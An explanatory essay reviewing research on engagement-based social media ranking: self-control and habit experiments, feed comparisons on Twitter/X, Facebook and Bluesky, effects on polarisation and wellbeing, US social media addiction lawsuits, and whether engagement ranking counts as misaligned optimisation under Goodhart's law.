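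In a 2020 experiment described in *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook advertisements and measured the time each spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Their 2026 policy brief, also called *Digital addiction*, sets out the results.

Some participants, chosen at random, could set a daily time limit for each app, starting the next day. Without being paid to, 89% set limits, and their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Participants were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks.

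Someone who pays to have her phone block Instagram tomorrow is revealing a preference by spending money, not just stating one. That preference conflicts with the one her scrolling reveals, and the platform records only the scrolling.

Another group received $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks, and they cut 56 minutes a day. Six weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps for 12 minutes a day less than people who were never paid, which suggests that some use is habit. A habit isn't necessarily harmful, but it can multiply the effect of poor self-control, because an extra hour tonight makes an extra hour next week more likely.

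Allcott and colleagues combined these results in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31% of the participants' social media use, or 48 minutes a day. The share is similar in the third version of the invented example, where 4 of the 14 videos are unwanted.

Participants differed widely from the average. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of them and more than 100 minutes for 13%. When asked about their phones in general, about 42% of people did not want to change how much they used them. Engagement may therefore be a fair measure of what one user wants and a very poor one for another, even if both spend two hours a day on the same app.

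People also seem to lose much less from overusing social media than they gain from using it. Allcott and colleagues put the loss at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year for all American users. They cite estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to its American users. The share of the benefit lost to overuse therefore appears to be far smaller than the four-fifths lost to unwanted videos in the invented example, at least for adults in 2020.

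The participants had chosen to join the study, and its surveys guided them through setting limits that matched their ideal use, so simply adding a limit feature to an app would probably achieve less. But the estimated effect of self-control problems rose when the researchers adjusted the sample to resemble the US population, and short videos have become much more popular since 2020. The experiment also measured time spent on whole apps, so it can't show how much of the overuse comes from ranking, since people can also stay up too late with a chronological feed or a web browser.

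In the original paper, Allcott and colleagues found evidence that people were partly unaware of their self-control problems and paid little attention to how habits form. This weakens the assumption that viewers foresee how much time they will waste. Some may keep opening an app because they expect a benefit that they don't get.

### When leaving alone is worse than staying

Leaving an app can also mean missing out if everyone else stays. Suppose all the students in a class use the same app to share photographs and arrange parties. One of them would want $40 to leave it for a month, because she would miss the invitations. But she would pay $10 to have the whole class leave, herself included. If her classmates feel the same, they all keep using an app they wish would disappear, and they look to the company like devoted users.

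*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, reports experiments with American college students who used TikTok and Instagram. Both apps were valuable to the students by the usual measure, which is the payment someone would need to give up an app while others keep it. When the researchers allowed for the harm an app does to people who aren't on it, the average value became negative. Many active users would have preferred a world without the app.

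The result makes the Facebook survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, in which the typical user wanted about $31 to leave for a month, harder to interpret. Each person was considering leaving alone, so part of that sum may be compensation for being the only one absent. It would still be risky to assume that most Facebook users want the site gone, because students depend heavily on knowing what their friends are doing, while someone who uses Facebook to follow distant cousins might miss it even if everyone left.

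Better ranking would not free people from such a trap. Even if the feed showed each student exactly the posts she most wanted to see, she might still wish the app had never existed.

### What Twitter's users thought of their ranked feeds

To test the ranking itself, researchers need to know what people think of the posts it selects. Milli and colleagues surveyed 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts the person followed. They left out advertisements, mixed the two sets and asked each person about every tweet, including whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

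Comparing the two feeds separates the effect of ranking from the effect of whom a user follows. Someone who follows angry people will see angry tweets in any order, so only the difference between the feeds reflects the algorithm's effect. The table gives these differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the answers varied. A positive number means the ranked feed scored higher.

| What the researchers asked about | All tweets | Political tweets |
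|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Wanting to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Milli and colleagues found that 62% of the political tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in the chronological feed. The tweets it chose were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations each. Readers felt worse about the other side after reading them.

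The last row of the table is the most direct evidence on whether engagement measures what people want. It shows that people preferred tweets ranked by engagement only very slightly overall, and liked the ranked political tweets less than the most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Earlier experiments inside Twitter had shown that people spent more time on the site when it ranked tweets by engagement, so if time spent were a good measure of what they wanted, they should have clearly preferred the ranked tweets.

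The effect on political tweets is small, less than a fifth of the typical variation in ratings, and doesn't show that people hated their ranked feeds. Readers felt a little happier after reading the algorithm's choices, as well as angrier, sadder and more anxious, so the ranking included some things they enjoyed. But a sophisticated system with access to years of behaviour ought to do better than a list sorted by time, and on political tweets it did worse.

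The participants were paid volunteers from an online panel, younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users in general. They also judged about twenty tweets in a row in a survey, which is unlike ordinary scrolling. Milli and colleagues excluded people who failed attention checks, but some of the remaining participants may have got tired.

A larger doubt is that Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter four months earlier may have affected the feed in ways that had little to do with ranking by engagement. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the same data in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, using 376 participants matched so that left and right were equally represented. Musk's account appeared in 94 of the participants' chronological feeds and 179 of their ranked ones. Accounts that he replied to or retweeted also gained visibility.

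Right-leaning accounts did better than left-leaning ones in the ranked feed, but that advantage disappeared once Efstratiou and colleagues controlled for attention from Musk, whether Twitter had verified the accounts, and how they posted. Accounts that posted more agitating material still did better. This fits the view that engagement ranking rewards provocation, though the effect sizes in Milli's study may not apply to Instagram or YouTube.

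### Values on X

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compares X's feed with what its users said they cared about in life. The researchers recruited 715 American users in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and political party.

The researchers used a list of 19 basic values by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which includes caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure. They used each participant's answers to rank the values by importance to that person. A language model labelled the values expressed in posts from accounts the participant followed, and the researchers measured which values made a post more likely to reach X's ranked "For You" feed.

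They then compared the two orders using a rank correlation, which runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones. The posts available from followed accounts matched people's own values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the correlation between people's values and those X's algorithm amplified was −0.15, meaning that the ranking favoured posts that suited them less.

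X tended to promote posts that expressed tradition, security and obedience to rules, and to demote those that expressed caring and concern for others. This would be a poor match for anyone who ranks caring high and tradition low. The correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. In a second study, Epstein and colleagues found correlations of −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. The mismatch is therefore well supported for Democrats, but there may be none for Republicans.

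Replies may explain part of it. The posts that people liked or reposted matched their values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans. People often like a post because they agree with it, but they may well reply to argue. The weights Twitter published in 2023 counted a predicted reply 27 times as heavily as a predicted like, so a few arguments could lead Twitter to show a user many more posts they would argue with.

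Stanford HAI's article about the study, *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), says that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The figures support this only for replies by Democrats. The figures for likes and reposts show the opposite.

The evidence on replies is also limited. The researchers had 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and replies made up 6.8% of such actions, so the result probably depends on about 65 replies. They did not test whether replying to such posts causes X to show more of them.

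Bier, X's former head of product, has since supported the explanation. He wrote that the system predicting replies had been the largest cause of ragebait (posts designed to make people angry). 404 Media reports that he also said X had cut ragebait about tenfold by giving much more weight to replies to friends. He published no data to support this, and X had an interest in saying it had fixed the problem.

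A mismatch in values is also weaker evidence than a direct complaint. A nurse who ranks caring first and security near the bottom may still want to read about a burglary in her street. Epstein and colleagues measured how closely the feed reflected people's values, while Milli and colleagues asked whether people wanted the tweets. The two studies used different methods, though the platform had the same owner during both. Their findings agree only for political tweets, since people in Milli's study liked the ranked tweets slightly more overall.

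### Ranking by what people say they want

If clicks mislead, a platform could ask people what they want and rank by their answers. Milli and colleagues simulated this by selecting the ten tweets each person most wanted to see from the roughly twenty that person had judged. These tweets were less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's own selection, and they left readers happier.

Nearly all the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side, and the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. Twitter's algorithm had shown people more tweets from their opponents than the chronological feed did (16% of political tweets, compared with 11%). Ranking by stated preference could therefore give people a calmer feed that seldom shows them opposing views.

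Milli and colleagues found a partial remedy. Many tweets tied because people could answer only yes, no or indifferent. When they broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility to the other side, hostile tweets became much rarer, and people saw no more of their own side than before. The pool of tweets was very small, and Twitter's algorithm had picked half of it. A platform choosing from thousands of posts might find civil ones from the other side that people would be glad to read.

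The echo chamber also suggests that many participants answered the survey honestly rather than to look good. They kept insults aimed at their opponents and dropped insults aimed at themselves, whereas someone trying to impress a researcher would presumably have asked for balance and civility.

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) tried to keep participants from giving answers that made them look good. They interviewed 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. The researchers asked them to build a news feed for an imaginary person instead of designing their own ideal feed.

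The participants rated the feeds they built as more satisfying than one designed to maximise engagement, and their feeds also drew on more reliable sources. Participants prioritised accuracy and a range of views, but kept some posts because the imaginary person would find them entertaining or relevant. One weakness of the method is that people may choose more worthwhile posts for someone else than they would read themselves. Kim and colleagues also deliberately excluded the four people whose behaviour matched what they said, so the study can describe the gap between what people say and what they do, but not show how common it is.

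*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, by Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), describes a working system that lets people rank their own feeds. A language model scores each post on Schwartz's 19 values, and the user decides how much to promote or demote each value. For instance, a person could turn caring up and dominance down and see the posts change order at once.

In two experiments, with 141 and 250 participants, people saw their own Twitter feed ranked both ways and were asked which version reflected their values. They chose correctly 72.6% of the time when the system used one value and 61.5% when it used several, according to the project's website, compared with 50% for guessing. The experiments tested whether people notice the difference, so they don't show that people would be happier with the new feed or would still be using it a month later.

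Across 188 feeds, the two rankings were almost unrelated, with an average rank correlation of 0.06, which means they agreed on which of two posts should come first about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Engagement therefore seems to say little about which posts express the values people ask for, at least when they can ask for any mixture of values.

Epstein has called the prospect of people seeing only posts that match their values "very scary", though he suspects that many would ask for variety if they thought about it. Milli's results give some reason to doubt that they would want variety in political posts. Epstein's colleague Michael Bernstein argues that feeds should neither reward confrontation nor show people only what they agree with.

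Platforms can combine engagement data with survey answers, as YouTube does when it uses surveys to predict satisfaction. Milli and colleagues report that 18 experts on seven major platforms agreed at a workshop that adding such predictions to a ranking can make people more likely to keep using a service. Companies may therefore profit from surveying their users.

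## What engagement ranking does to people and politics

Critics of engagement-based ranking say that it fills feeds with angry politics, sets people against one another and makes them unhappy. These are separate claims, because people can see more angry posts without changing their opinions, and can change their opinions without feeling worse. Experiments give strong evidence that ranking changes what people see. The evidence that it changes what they think is weaker and varies between platforms, and any effect on their well-being is even harder to detect.

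### What people see

Academics worked with researchers at Meta on the largest of these experiments, around the 2020 US presidential election. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved a random group of consenting users from the usual ranked feed to a chronological one for three months. About 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram took part, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). Meta could reject a research design on legal, privacy or practical grounds but could not censor the findings.

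On both platforms, people with the chronological feed spent much less time and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Facebook's ranking therefore seemed to reduce how much unreliable material people saw while showing them more uncivil posts.

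A chronological feed is an awkward baseline because it gives the most space to whoever posts most often. Facebook users join groups and follow pages expecting software to filter the posts. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* argues that posts collected in this way make sense only in a ranked feed. Some of the drop in time spent may therefore be due to the chronological feed being worse, and time spent would also drop if the company had ranked posts by quality and then stopped.

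A more serious dispute concerns the ranked feed in this experiment. Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. These changes altered the feed that the comparison group saw, but Guess and colleagues did not report them. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) uses other data from Meta to show that the share of news views that went to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% while the changes were probably in force, from 3 November 2020 to early March 2021. That period overlaps with the last seven weeks of the thirteen-week experiment.

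A rough calculation suggests that the emergency changes could account for nearly half of the difference between the two feeds. Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed, or about 59 posts for every 100 in the chronological feed. If the emergency changes had cut the ranked feed's total by 24% throughout the experiment and left the chronological feed alone, the ranked feed would otherwise have contained about 78. To account for the whole difference, the changes would have had to remove 41% of the untrustworthy posts. The calculation is only a guide, because a surge of election misinformation may, as Bagchi and colleagues note, have hidden a larger effect than the one they measured, and because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently.

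The original researchers replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the ranking Facebook used at the time, and that their conclusions stood. Meta said it had been open about the emergency measures, but an independent observer of the project said the researchers had not widely discussed them, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. Readers who took the study to describe Facebook in an ordinary month were mistaken.

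Both sides also rely on someone having identified the unreliable sources. Guess and colleagues counted a post as untrustworthy if it came from a user with at least two reports against them. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), an Australian university's article about related research, points out that anything fact-checkers miss then counts as trustworthy. It cites one estimate that unflagged misleading posts about COVID vaccines had 46 times the total impact of those that fact-checkers caught.

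X's ranking changed people's feeds in a different direction. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026) ran an experiment in the summer of 2023 without the company's help, using X's option to switch between a ranked and a chronological feed. Several hundred participants installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts they would see under each setting.

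| Type of post | Share of chronological feed | Share of ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |

The largest change was that posts from news organisations fell by more than half. Conservative posts gained more than liberal ones, though liberal posts were still almost twice as common. Even in Democrats' feeds, conservative material rose from 5.4% to 9.3% of political posts.

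These figures can't show whether the pursuit of engagement caused the tilt. Elon Musk, X's owner, may have had other aims, but Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study that found Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing posts in 2016, long before he bought the company.

William Brady, a psychologist at Northwestern University, and his colleagues avoided this difficulty by writing the ranking software themselves. The social network Bluesky lets outsiders build feeds, so the researchers gave 2,000 American users one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One imitated the engagement ranking of X and Meta, and another was chronological. The engagement feed contained roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election and nearly 80% more after it, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts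 exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026).

If 10 of every 100 posts in the chronological feed expressed outrage, about 14 of every 100 in the engagement feed would have done so before the election and 18 afterwards. An owner's politics could not have produced this increase. It is the cleanest evidence so far that ranking by predicted engagement amplifies outrage by itself, and it agrees with what Milli and colleagues found in Twitter's feed in 2023. However, Bluesky's users lean left, and an imitation of X's ranking may differ from the original in important ways.

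The remaining feed showed less from people who post constantly and fewer posts likely to be toxic. Brady describes this as evening out users' voices without making a "top-down decision about content itself" (quoted in Kellogg Insight's *Can we take the doom out of scrolling*). People who used this feed saw less outrage than those with the engagement feed, and after the election they said they enjoyed Bluesky more.

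### What people think

Most of these researchers measured affective polarisation, which is the difference between how people feel about their own party and about the other. They asked participants to rate each party's supporters on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). In the United States the gap between the two ratings has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over the past four decades.

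Guess and colleagues found no significant change in affective polarisation, in how far apart people were on political issues, or in what they knew about politics. A companion experiment removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds for three months. Their polarisation did not change either, but they knew less about the news, because more reshared posts came from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones.

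A finding of "no significant change" does not rule out a small one. Cunningham (2023) points out that the effects on polarisation in three of the Meta experiments were all below 0.03 standard deviations, and that participants had used the altered feeds for only about six weeks on average when they answered the survey. These results are good evidence that Facebook's ranking was not rapidly polarising Americans in late 2020, but poor evidence about the effects of the previous ten years of ranked feeds.

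The experiment on X addresses that gap because it included people who were not already using the ranked feed. Of the 4,965 participants, 76% used the ranked feed before the experiment and 24% used the chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks, so some people switched to the ranked feed, some switched to the chronological feed, and the rest stayed on the feed they already used. The table gives the effects in percentage points.

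| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calls the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching the ranking on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off are. The estimates for switching it on are imprecise because they come from only 1,206 people. For example, the true effect on opinions about the Trump investigations could plausibly be from 1 to 10 points. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the change.

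The accounts people follow may explain the one-way effect. Suppose a woman who has always used the chronological feed switches to the ranked one. It shows her a post by a conservative activist she has never heard of, and she follows him. If she later goes back to the chronological feed, she will still see his posts. People who have used the ranked feed for years already follow such activists, so switching off the ranking removes little of what persuades them.

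The data fit this account. If shown a chronological feed after the experiment, participants who had tried the ranked feed would see 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those who had not. But people who choose a chronological feed may also react differently to what they read. They tended to be older, more educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for these differences didn't remove the asymmetry, though Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that they could not adjust for personality.

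If Facebook works the same way, the experiment by Guess and colleagues could not have detected much of the ranking's influence, because it only switched the ranking off. Nobody has published the reverse experiment on Facebook. On X, switching the ranking on or off had no effect on affective polarisation or on which party people supported. Lasting following habits can explain why opinions didn't move back when the ranking was switched off, but not why people's dislike of the other party didn't change when it was switched on.

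### Changing which posts come first

Two later experiments did change how people felt about the other party. The researchers moved particular kinds of post up or down the feed instead of replacing a ranked feed with a chronological one.

In the summer of 2024, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited 1,256 X users whose feeds contained at least some politics (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, 2024, a preprint of an article in Science). A language model scored each political post on eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democracy, such as support for political violence or distrust of the other side. It flagged posts with four or more signs, which made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

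For a week, a browser extension pushed the flagged posts far down one group's feeds, which cut the number they saw by 91%. This group became 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than a comparison group. Another group, whose feeds had flagged posts added, became 2.5 degrees colder. Three-quarters of participants noticed no change in their experience, so they were probably not just giving the answers the researchers hoped for. Both estimates are uncertain, and the improvement could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 4 degrees.

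The effect might have faded after that week. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months, from September 2024 to February 2025. Three of the five came from a competition among researchers. One ranking favoured posts that showed curiosity or compassion, and a second did the same while demoting insults and outrage. A third replaced political posts with ones likely to interest supporters of both parties, and a fourth replaced them with ones that contradicted stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans. The fifth added news from 95 credible sources with varied politics.

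Across all five rankings and 9,386 participants, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap on the thermometer narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. People felt warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own. Only the ranking that demoted outrage and the one that added news had statistically significant effects individually. The researchers found no change in empathy for the other side, support for political violence or knowledge of the news, even among people who received extra news.

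The researchers had planned to examine ten outcomes, and ten independent tests at the usual 5% significance threshold have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive. The result on polarisation only just passed that threshold, but Piccardi and colleagues found a change of similar size using a different method, which makes it easier to believe.

The alternative rankings hardly affected how long people stayed. Users spent about 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. In an earlier experiment, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic posts, and time on Facebook fell by about a tenth. A platform may lose less user time by moving hostile posts down the feed than by removing them.

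### Why the experiments disagree

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Effect on affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues, Facebook and Instagram | Ranking switched off for three months | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues, X | Ranking switched on or off for seven weeks | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues, X | Hostile posts moved down or up for a week | 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 degrees colder towards the other party |
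| Stray and colleagues, Facebook, Reddit and X | Five other rankings for six months | Gap narrowed by 1.5 degrees |

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "significant". The fall of 0.027 standard deviations that Stray and colleagues detected is below Cunningham's ceiling of 0.03 for the Meta experiments, so Facebook's ranking could have had an effect of about that size in 2020 without contradicting either set of results.

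Switching to a chronological feed also changes many things at once. Facebook users given one saw less incivility but more politics, and the effects of these changes could have cancelled out. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the posts they expected to cause hostility, which gave them a better chance of finding an effect. Their result shows that a feed's content can affect how people feel about political opponents, but not how much of the existing hostility is due to engagement ranking, since many flagged posts would also appear in a chronological feed.

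The results also depend on what researchers ask about. People's feelings about a party build up over decades, but their opinions about a current criminal investigation may rest on a few weeks of news. That could explain why ranking on X changed views of Trump's legal troubles but not party loyalty. Brady and his colleagues asked about participants' beliefs about other users, which change even more easily. People with the engagement feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, and they underestimated how inappropriate other people found toxic posts. But they did not post, like or share differently from other participants.

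Experiments on YouTube have mostly found small effects on opinion. Liu and colleagues (2025) built an imitation of the site with real YouTube videos, then gave some people recommendations that heavily favoured one political side. In four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, this had little effect on people's views on the policies in the videos. Each person used the site only briefly, and Stray and colleagues warn that results from simulated platforms may not apply to real ones. Studies of YouTube itself have also found little evidence of "filter bubbles", in which software shows people only views like their own. When Haroon and colleagues nudged the real site's recommendations towards news, people watched more news, from a wider range of sources. Recommendations can evidently change what people watch without changing their opinions much, at least in the short run.

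Like holdout groups, these experiments do not measure how ranking affects the people who write the posts. If one user in a thousand gets a calmer feed, politicians and publishers still write for the other 999. Stray and colleagues therefore expect that a platform that adopted one of their rankings for everyone would reduce polarisation by more than they measured, which is plausible but untested.

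### How people fare

Changing the order of posts has had little measurable effect on people's wellbeing. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect after seven weeks on X, whichever feed people switched to, and Stray and colleagues found none after six months on three platforms.

Hostile posts seem to affect people's mood while they are reading. In short surveys that Piccardi and colleagues placed in the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated their anger 5 points lower on a 100-point scale and their sadness nearly 4 points lower. Those who saw more reported increases of about the same size. When the researchers asked after the experiment how people had felt on social media over the past week, the differences were no longer significant.

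A feed that is better for politics can also be slightly less pleasant. Participants in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge reported a few more bad experiences than the comparison group. The difference came mainly from participants who received extra news or posts that challenged stereotypes. News is often upsetting, and the added posts came from accounts that people hadn't chosen to follow.

Studies have found larger effects when people left a platform altogether. The economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and two colleagues paid a random group of Americans to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Their wellbeing improved by about 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. They also became less polarised and knew less about the news. In a larger study before the 2020 election, people who left Facebook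 for six weeks scored 0.06 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, anxiety and depression than people who left for one week. The improvement for Instagram was 0.04 standard deviations.

These gains are real but small, and they can't be attributed to losing the ranked feed, because deactivating Facebook also removes advertisements, notifications, other people's photographs and messages from friends. Deactivation studies also test what happens when one person leaves and everyone else stays, so they can't measure the collective trap that Bursztyn and colleagues found among students.

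### The trials over addictive design

Nearly all the participants in these experiments were adults, while most of the lawsuits against social media companies concern children. By late October 2026, young people and their families had filed more than 3,300 cases in California's state courts, and more than 1,000 school districts had also sued, according to *What's the latest in US trials*, a Reuters overview in The Standard. The plaintiffs claim that Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap deliberately designed their products to keep young users hooked. The companies deny causing a mental health crisis.

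A 20-year-old woman whose lawyers call her Kaley brought the first personal injury case to reach a jury. She had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and told the court that she was on social media "all day long" as a child. She said the two services had contributed to her depression, body dysmorphia and suicidal thoughts. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had designed and operated their products negligently and had failed to warn users of the dangers.

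The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages after deciding that the companies had acted with "malice, oppression or fraud". It held Meta responsible for 70% and YouTube for 30%. The jurors deliberated for nine days and were not unanimous, according to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*.

Meta's internal documents showed that the company knew children under 13 were using Instagram. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, acknowledged this in court and said he had wanted faster progress in identifying them. The News International's *‘Addictive by design’* also reports testimony suggesting that Meta valued young users because they were likely to stay for years. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, called extreme use "problematic" but denied that it was addiction. This evidence of what Meta knew and wanted is relevant to negligence and punitive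 damages, but it doesn't measure how Instagram affected the children who used it.

The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). Both companies appealed in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict*, 2026; ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). Meta says nobody can link a teenager's mental health to a single app, and YouTube says it is a streaming service, not social media.

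There has been no second verdict on the same question. The next individual case, due for trial in Los Angeles in the summer, ended when TikTok, Snap and YouTube settled and the plaintiff dropped his claims against Meta. Another teenager settled with TikTok in August and dropped her case against the other companies. In a later Los Angeles case, Snap, the last remaining defendant, settled on 2 November, two days before opening statements were due, according to The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026).

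In August, several days into another trial, Meta had settled with nearly all the states that were suing it. PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports that the company also agreed to stronger safety measures for children. Reuters puts the total at up to $18 billion over ten years, $5 billion of which depends on YouTube, TikTok and Snap making similar deals. The size of the settlement suggests that Meta feared losing, though settling also spared Zuckerberg from testifying. The amount reflects legal risk as well as any harm.

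Meta faces much larger penalties in New Mexico, in cases that have little to do with engagement. It must pay more than $940 million over the sexual exploitation of children on its platforms, and a judge ordered it to pay $25 billion for misleading statements about data privacy. Meta has said it will appeal.

Even if Kaley's verdict survives, it can't take the place of an experiment. Her lawyers had to prove that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her suffering, not that she would otherwise have been well. Meta argued that her troubles came from a turbulent home life. Jurors could weigh that claim against hers, but they couldn't observe the same girl growing up in the same home without Instagram. YouTube's 30% is its share of the blame, not an estimate of how much of her depression it caused.

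The verdict provides even less evidence about ranking than about the other features of these apps. According to Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial*, jurors were told to disregard the content of the posts and videos Kaley saw, because American law shields companies from liability for what their users post. Her lawyers concentrated on endless feeds, autoplay and notifications. Engagement ranking works by choosing content, which the jury could not consider.

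The small average effects in the experiments also don't show that the jury was wrong. Suppose an app severely harms 2% of teenagers, lowering their wellbeing by one standard deviation, and has no effect on the rest. Average wellbeing would fall by only 0.02 standard deviations, less than Stray and colleagues could detect among more than 9,000 adults. Yet among a million teenagers, 20,000 would be severely harmed. To detect this harm, researchers would need a large experiment on teenagers that followed the most vulnerable separately. Meta could run one by introducing its new limits for a random half of its teenage users a few months before the rest.

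## Whether this is misaligned optimisation: the argument, premise by premise

A jury can find a company negligent without deciding whether its software pursues the wrong goal. Many critics of engagement ranking make that further charge. They call it misaligned optimisation, meaning effective pursuit of a target that differs from the goal of the people the system should serve, by which they usually mean its users. Step by step, the argument runs:

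1. The system maximises a measurable target.
2. The target differs from what users would endorse.
3. Pushing harder on the target widens the gap.
4. The gap causes the harm, and not users' choices, the supply of content or the owner's aims.
5. So the harm is a case of misaligned optimisation.

A company could accept the first three premises and still reject the conclusion, for instance by arguing that people would have found the same angry posts without its help.

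### Whether the system has a target

X's published code seems to establish the first premise, since it scores each post and sorts by score. But X keeps changing the weights, so the exact target doesn't stay the same for long.

A/B tests can provide a steadier objective than the ranking formula, because a company that keeps whichever versions raise time spent is pursuing time spent, however often the formula changes. The premise therefore describes the company's process of testing and choosing versions better than it describes the ranking code. People take part in that process and can reject a version that did well in its test.

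### What users would endorse

The second premise has reasonable support. Twitter users surveyed by Milli and colleagues wanted the ranked political tweets less than the newest ones from accounts they followed, and people in an experiment by Allcott and colleagues were willing to pay for limits on their own use. Across all tweets, however, the surveyed Twitter users slightly preferred the ranked ones.

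Users also want different things. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite research in which some people wanted no unreliable posts in their feeds, while others wanted to see them so they could discuss them with friends and relatives who had seen them. Any single rule about such posts would be wrong for one group or the other.

The premise can hold despite this disagreement, because it requires only that users would reject the present target, not that they would agree on a replacement. Both groups could reasonably object to a feed that selects unreliable posts by their chance of getting a reply. Someone who is happy with nearly everything in the feed would not object, so the argument fails at this premise for that person.

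### Whether more optimisation widens the gap

The third premise is a version of Goodhart's law, which in its popular form is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart originally observed in the 1970s that statistical patterns tend to break down once governments rely on them for control.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) cites a 2018 paper by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant that distinguishes four ways this can happen. The examples in the table are invented.

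| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the highest score also selects for errors in the score | The video with the highest predicted watch time probably has a prediction that is too high |
| Extremal | The usual pattern fails at the extremes | Longer viewing usually means more interest, but the longest session belongs to someone asleep |
| Causal | Raising the measure doesn't raise the goal that normally accompanies it | Satisfied people open an app often, but prompting them to open it doesn't satisfy them |
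| Adversarial | Other people learn to raise the measure for their own ends | A video maker stretches a 90-second lesson to ten minutes |

With regressional errors alone, the top choice is usually worse than predicted but still better than a random one. The other three types can make it worse than a choice made with less effort.

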